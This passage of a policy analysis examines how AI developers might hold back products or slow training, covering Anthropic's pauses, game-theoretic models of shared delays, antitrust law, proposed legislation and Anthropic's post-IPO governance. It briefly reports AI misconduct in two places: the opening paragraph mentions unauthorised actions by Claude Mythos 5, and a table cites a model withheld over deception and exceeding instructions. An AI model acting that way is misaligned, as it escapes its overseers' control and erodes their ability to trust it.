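Incidents did prompt an earlier pause. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks in the summer, after incidents including unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

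Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated that the same delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Both can be right. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of its lead, but it postpones dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues and so does everyone else's.

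The delay could also cost Anthropic some sales. A finished model released six weeks late would start with a revenue share about a third smaller, based on Zhang and colleagues' figures for OpenRouter. Large companies change suppliers more slowly than OpenRouter's users do, and some investors told Reuters in September that this protected Anthropic.

Moving staff to other teams may slow research more than the training delay does. Constantin reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from its core capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. If this removed a tenth of the labour spent making models more capable, Greenblatt's formula implies that progress would be about 6% slower, a loss of roughly three weeks over a year. The actual effect depends on how much of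 the work AI systems now do and whether the staff later move back.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for the industry, and attributes the gap to competition and investor pressure. Lifland estimates that the 14-day rule, if it stayed in force while AI took over more and more of its own development, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

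These are small amounts compared with the extra time Amodei has said he wants. In September he wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock found that the 14-day rule delays superintelligence by 37 days, which is about 10% of one year or 5% of two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Anthropic's offer amounts to slowing down to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of full self-improvement and dangerously capable AI. Waiting 14 days after each would add at most 12 weeks.

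Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, to $98.85, according to Parekh, after falling below the $83 offer price the week before. The rise added roughly $130 billion to the company's value, though the essay may not have been the only cause. Investors may have decided that six weeks hardly matters, or that a company with better security is worth more. Either way, Anthropic could raise more money by selling shares after announcing its restraint than before. If other developers see the same pattern, slowing down a little may look less expensive to them, but it won't reduce the flow of capital into AI.

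Rivals responded mostly with statements. Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay that day, which Lotz says proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. The day before, Google DeepMind had attributed a leap in its Gemini models to AI's ability to improve itself.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company sometimes gives something up to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. He also argues that Anthropic induces others to race by racing toward superintelligence, whatever good example it sets. On that view, delaying a product by a few weeks offsets only a small part of how much Anthropic has sped up the field.

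### Why these cases are a weak test

If Google hides a chatbot that would have been popular, investors learn equally little about demand whether Google feared bad publicity or wanted to prevent a race. So holding back products to prevent misuse or misalignment could in principle slow an investment boom by accident. But a developer's reasons influence which products it holds back, for how long, and how much it says about them.

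| Held back | For how long | Stated concern | Had similar products already proved popular? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LaMDA | Nearly two years after its announcement | Safety, fairness and reputation | No |
| The first Claude | Nearly a year | A race, and too little time for safety | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About two months | Hacking | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released, but soon replaced | Deception and exceeding instructions | Yes |
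| Anthropic's next generation | At least six weeks before training | Theft and misalignment | Yes |

By 2026 investors already knew that businesses would pay billions of dollars for AI, so they would have learned little about the size of the market from another strong model. The developers also kept selling their earlier models and announced most of their pauses. A company that wanted to lower expectations would instead have held back a new kind of product before anyone knew it would sell, and said nothing about it.

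Spending on AI kept rising while developers held products back. Between January and October, the four largest technology companies raised their spending plans for 2026 by roughly a tenth. Restraint may still have had an effect, since the companies might have planned to spend slightly more without it. But even if holding back Claude Mythos Preview cost Anthropic $2 billion in sales, a generous assumption, that would be about 0.3% of what the four companies were spending, which is too small to detect in the totals.

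The two older cases are better tests because developers had not yet learned from ChatGPT how many people wanted a chatbot. No rush of investment into chatbots began while Google and Anthropic were holding theirs back, which fits the argument for restraint. But neither company could prevent the boom once OpenAI decided to release ChatGPT, and both launched their own chatbots within four months.

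## Agreements, laws and company structures that could make restraint last

A developer that holds a product back alone pays the whole cost, while its rivals take the customers. Suppose two developers have finished similar products, and each can sell now or hold back for six months. In this invented example, the first number is A's return in billions of dollars and the second is B's:

| | B holds back | B sells |
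|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| A sells | 10, 2 | 5, 5 |

These returns form a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers would rather hold back together than sell together, because they would spend less on competing and run a smaller risk of an accident that damages the whole industry. But each earns $2 billion more by selling if the other holds back, and $3 billion more if the other sells too.

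Agreements, laws and company structures can each change these returns. The next table shows what one developer would get from holding back or selling under different arrangements:

| Arrangement | If the rival holds back: hold / sell | If the rival sells: hold / sell | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 / 10 | 2 / 5 | Sell |
| Each owns 30% of the other | 8 / 7.6 | 4.4 / 5 | Do what the rival does |
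| Whoever sells alone pays the other 2.5 | 8 / 7.5 | 4.5 / 5 | Do what the rival does |
| The government fines anyone who sells early 4 | 8 / 6 | 2 / 1 | Hold back |
| The developer's directors value restraint at 4 | 12 / 10 | 6 / 5 | Hold back |

A fine changes both developers' returns, but a board that values restraint changes only its own company's choice. That company would hold back and earn $2 billion, while its rival would still sell and earn $10 billion.

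Some developers may not want a shared delay at all, as Karnofsky now believes. A fine would still work on a developer that valued selling together at $9 billion instead of $5 billion, but the fine would have to exceed $7 billion.

### Agreements between developers

Askell and colleagues give a simple condition for cooperation. They are writing about safety standards rather than delayed products, but the reasoning is the same. If p is the probability that the rival will hold back, a developer should hold back too when

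p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

In this model, two developers each choose whether to hold back or sell, and each one's return depends on both choices. With no arrangement in place, a developer earns more by selling whatever its rival does, so no amount of trust is enough to make holding back the better choice. If the developers own 30% of each other, each should hold back once it is more than 60% sure that the other will.

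Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation easier, all of which follow from this formula. Developers are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, gain a lot by cooperating, lose little if a rival breaks its word, gain little by breaking their own, and would all do badly in a race. A close contest makes cooperation harder because a developer can gain more by breaking its word and has more reason to expect its rival to do so.

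Developers launch new products every few months, and this repetition makes a shared delay easier to sustain. A developer that breaks the delay earns $10 billion instead of $8 billion in that round. If its rival then stops cooperating, it earns $5 billion instead of $8 billion in every later round. It does better to keep its word as long as it values each round at least 40% as much as the one before. But a developer that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead doesn't expect to lose anything in later rounds. Askell and colleagues make a similar point about very rapid progress.

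An agreement not to sell is easier to check than an agreement not to train, since rivals can see a product launch but not what happens inside a data centre. The developers would still have to decide what counts as selling, because a "preview" for fifty large companies could bring in much of the revenue of a full launch.

Some industries have set up programmes to regulate themselves. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, run by the American chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which carries out inspections and shares good practice among nuclear operators. People who study self-regulation generally consider the nuclear programme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties. If so, agreements among AI developers would probably also work better with a regulator to enforce them.

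Karnofsky suggested in 2022 that a leading developer could make deals with its competitors, ranging from limited collaboration to mergers. Rivals could also own part of the leader, so that they would benefit from its success. In the example, each developer would have to own more than 25% of the other before a shared delay became stable, and more than 37.5% before it would hold back whatever the other did. A quarter of Anthropic was worth about $440 billion at the end of its first day of trading. If only one company owns a stake in the other, the stake restrains only the owner. Google has been an investor in Anthropic since 2023, and the two still compete hard for customers.

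Companies outside an agreement can also take advantage of it. If American developers agreed to hold back a product for six months, a Chinese developer with an open-weight model three months behind might offer something similar halfway through.

### Competition law

An agreement between companies to delay products may be illegal even if they want to make AI safer. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, with little further inquiry. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Section 1 doesn't prevent a developer from delaying a product on its own, because that involves no agreement.

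Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI business) on 18 September 2026. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products and want triple damages and an injunction (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They argue that a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

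The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. It treats Amodei's September essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow legal waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. OpenAI's policy chief later confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan notes that the consumers don't accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns. The consumers may find it hard to prove an agreement to slow down, because the clearest public commitment was to let outside evaluators in, which doesn't delay any particular product.

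Even a fairly small legal risk could undo an agreement. Suppose a shared delay gives each developer a one in three chance of paying triple damages on $1 billion of harm. That costs each developer $1 billion on average, so its return from the delay falls from $8 billion to $7 billion. If they own 30% of each other, selling alone is worth $7.6 billion, so the delay is no longer stable. The contract in which a developer pays its rival for selling alone could also fail, because courts generally won't enforce an illegal agreement.

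Agreements on commercial restraint are hard to defend under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that competition would lead to unsafe work, but the Court rejected this defence. Developers that agreed to hold back a profitable product to avoid starting a race would also have to argue that competition is dangerous. They could defend a shared safety test more easily, because each could still try to pass it first.

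The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects antitrust experts' opinions on coordinated slowdowns. Most of those it quotes oppose a special exemption, but many want government agencies to explain what is allowed. A company can already ask the Justice Department for a "business review letter", which says whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought an antitrust case involving engineers might prevent agencies from accepting safety benefits as a justification for harming competition. The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't name the experts or say how many there were, so the paper is useful for its arguments but is weak evidence of what antitrust experts in general think.

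AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration suspects them of trying to protect themselves from competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. The suspicion is reasonable, because established developers could use an agreement to keep prices high or avoid spending on better products, and outsiders would struggle to tell this from caution.

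The European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). Companies must now judge for themselves whether an agreement's benefits justify the restriction, and they risk a fine if they are wrong. The EU has since written only one informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors, the article adds, and it covers sustainability. The EU's top antitrust official seems unlikely to extend it to slowdowns, judging by the Law360 headline *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. That view is nearly the opposite of the argument that races increase risk. An American official quoted in the Law360 article was more open, and wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

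### Laws that apply to every frontier developer

Legislation would avoid much of this difficulty, because a company that obeys a law doesn't need an agreement with its rivals. In June 2026 Amodei had already called for mandatory tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. His November essay proposes a wider law based on five principles, which Parekh summarises. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

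- They would assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models, and could block a release or further training inside the company.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, as supervisors do at some banks.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
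- They could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

The waiting period is Amodei's "speed limit" of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could make much longer. The developer could sell the model to anyone during the wait, so the rule limits research but not revenue. This is nearly the opposite of commercial restraint, and it might gain more time. The AI Futures Project estimates that a 60-day wait would gain about four months, several times Christiano's estimate for the release of ChatGPT.

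The rule could be hard to enforce. A developer might improve its models in steps too small to count as "significantly greater capabilities", or claim that a model was only helping with security when it was also speeding up research. The embedded evaluators could look for this, which is one reason the principles would work better together.

Testers' power to block releases would directly affect only dangerous products. A safe model that could do most of a bookkeeper's work would pass, and its success could still attract investors and rivals. The law might also reduce investment, because the risk of a blocked release would make winning worth less. In the simple contest model, total spending is proportional to the value of the prize, so if that risk lowered the value by 10%, companies would spend 10% less. That reduction could easily be smaller than the increase from one popular product.

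Häggström objects that Amodei won't apply the longer waiting period to Anthropic unless competitors do the same. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that outcome. The first table shows why Amodei wants competitors to wait too, but it includes only the companies' returns. A delay can be worthwhile even if the developer loses money and its rivals don't follow, as long as it prevents enough harm to everyone else.

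Other critics don't want AI companies to design their own restrictions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. Karpf was responding to the September essay. The November principles partly meet this objection by giving governments more power, but a company that helps write the rules could still shape them to suit itself.

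The principles would also leave existing liability in place, so a developer could obey the new law and still have to pay for harm it carelessly caused. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with this and with letting states pass stricter laws. He doesn't think liability would be enough by itself. A company can't compensate everyone after a large enough catastrophe, so the threat of damages doesn't make it as careful as it should be.

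An American law would not cover developers in China. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to preserve America's lead, and hopes governments can eventually coordinate across borders. His November essay mentions one small step, a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other.

Two recent political agreements do much less. On 29 September 2026 several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei writes that it supports evaluators inside companies, and Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies agreed to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*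 (2026), it includes promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but no deadlines or common limits on risk. None of these reported commitments restricts how quickly companies release products. A company might delay a launch if an audit found a serious fault, but it could still go ahead.

### Investors, founders and Anthropic's trust

A developer that wants to hold a product back might still give in to its shareholders. In *What AI companies can do today to help*, Karnofsky says that shareholders can normally replace a company's directors, and could sue an ordinary corporation for refusing to deploy a profitable but dangerous system. He suggests becoming a public benefit corporation, whose directors can consider society's interests as well as shareholders', or putting a nonprofit in control. He also recommends public or internal commitments about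 when to stop, though he thinks they should generally be non-binding because nobody can predict the circumstances well enough. Anthropic abandoned its commitment to pause, which shows that such promises may give little protection.

Karnofsky's advice to choose investors who would accept costly decisions works best while a company is private. Since 19 November 2026, anyone has been able to buy shares in Anthropic on the stock market. The company can warn buyers what to expect, but it can't turn away those who only want a high return.

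Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, gives its public shareholders very little power. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) describes the arrangement set out in Anthropic's October filing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic shares, elects most of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a separate company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but Anthropic can amend the arrangement.

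Anthropic's structure protects restraint very well against pressure from public shareholders. If the company held back a model that would have earned $10 billion and every public shareholder objected, they could not elect a majority of the board, and the founders could outvote them on nearly any other question.

Even without control of the votes, shareholders can respond to a delay by selling their shares. At Anthropic's first-day value of $1.75 trillion, selling new shares worth 5% of the company would raise about $88 billion. If a delay made the share price fall by a fifth, the same sale would raise $70 billion. Employees who own shares would also lose money, and some might leave for a rival. Anthropic's long-term compute contracts may be an even stronger reason to keep selling its products, since they bind the company no matter who controls the votes.

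The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and can do so without losing their voting control. The pledge reduces their personal gain from a high share price, but they may want one just as much, because it would mean more money for the causes they support. If the founders wanted to move faster than was safe, the trust would be the main check inside the company. It could choose directors who favoured caution, but the voting arrangement does not require it to.

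The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, including those of computer scientist Judea Pearl and psychologist Steven Pinker.

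Some of the signers want AI to develop faster, so their reasons for signing may differ. The statement also came 12 days before Amodei announced the training delay and the 14-day wait, which are at least some evidence against it. But the statement identifies a danger that the voting structure doesn't address. Karnofsky's advice assumes that a company's leaders want to be careful and need protection from investors who don't. If the founders are determined to race, their 50.1% makes it harder for cautious shareholders to stop them.
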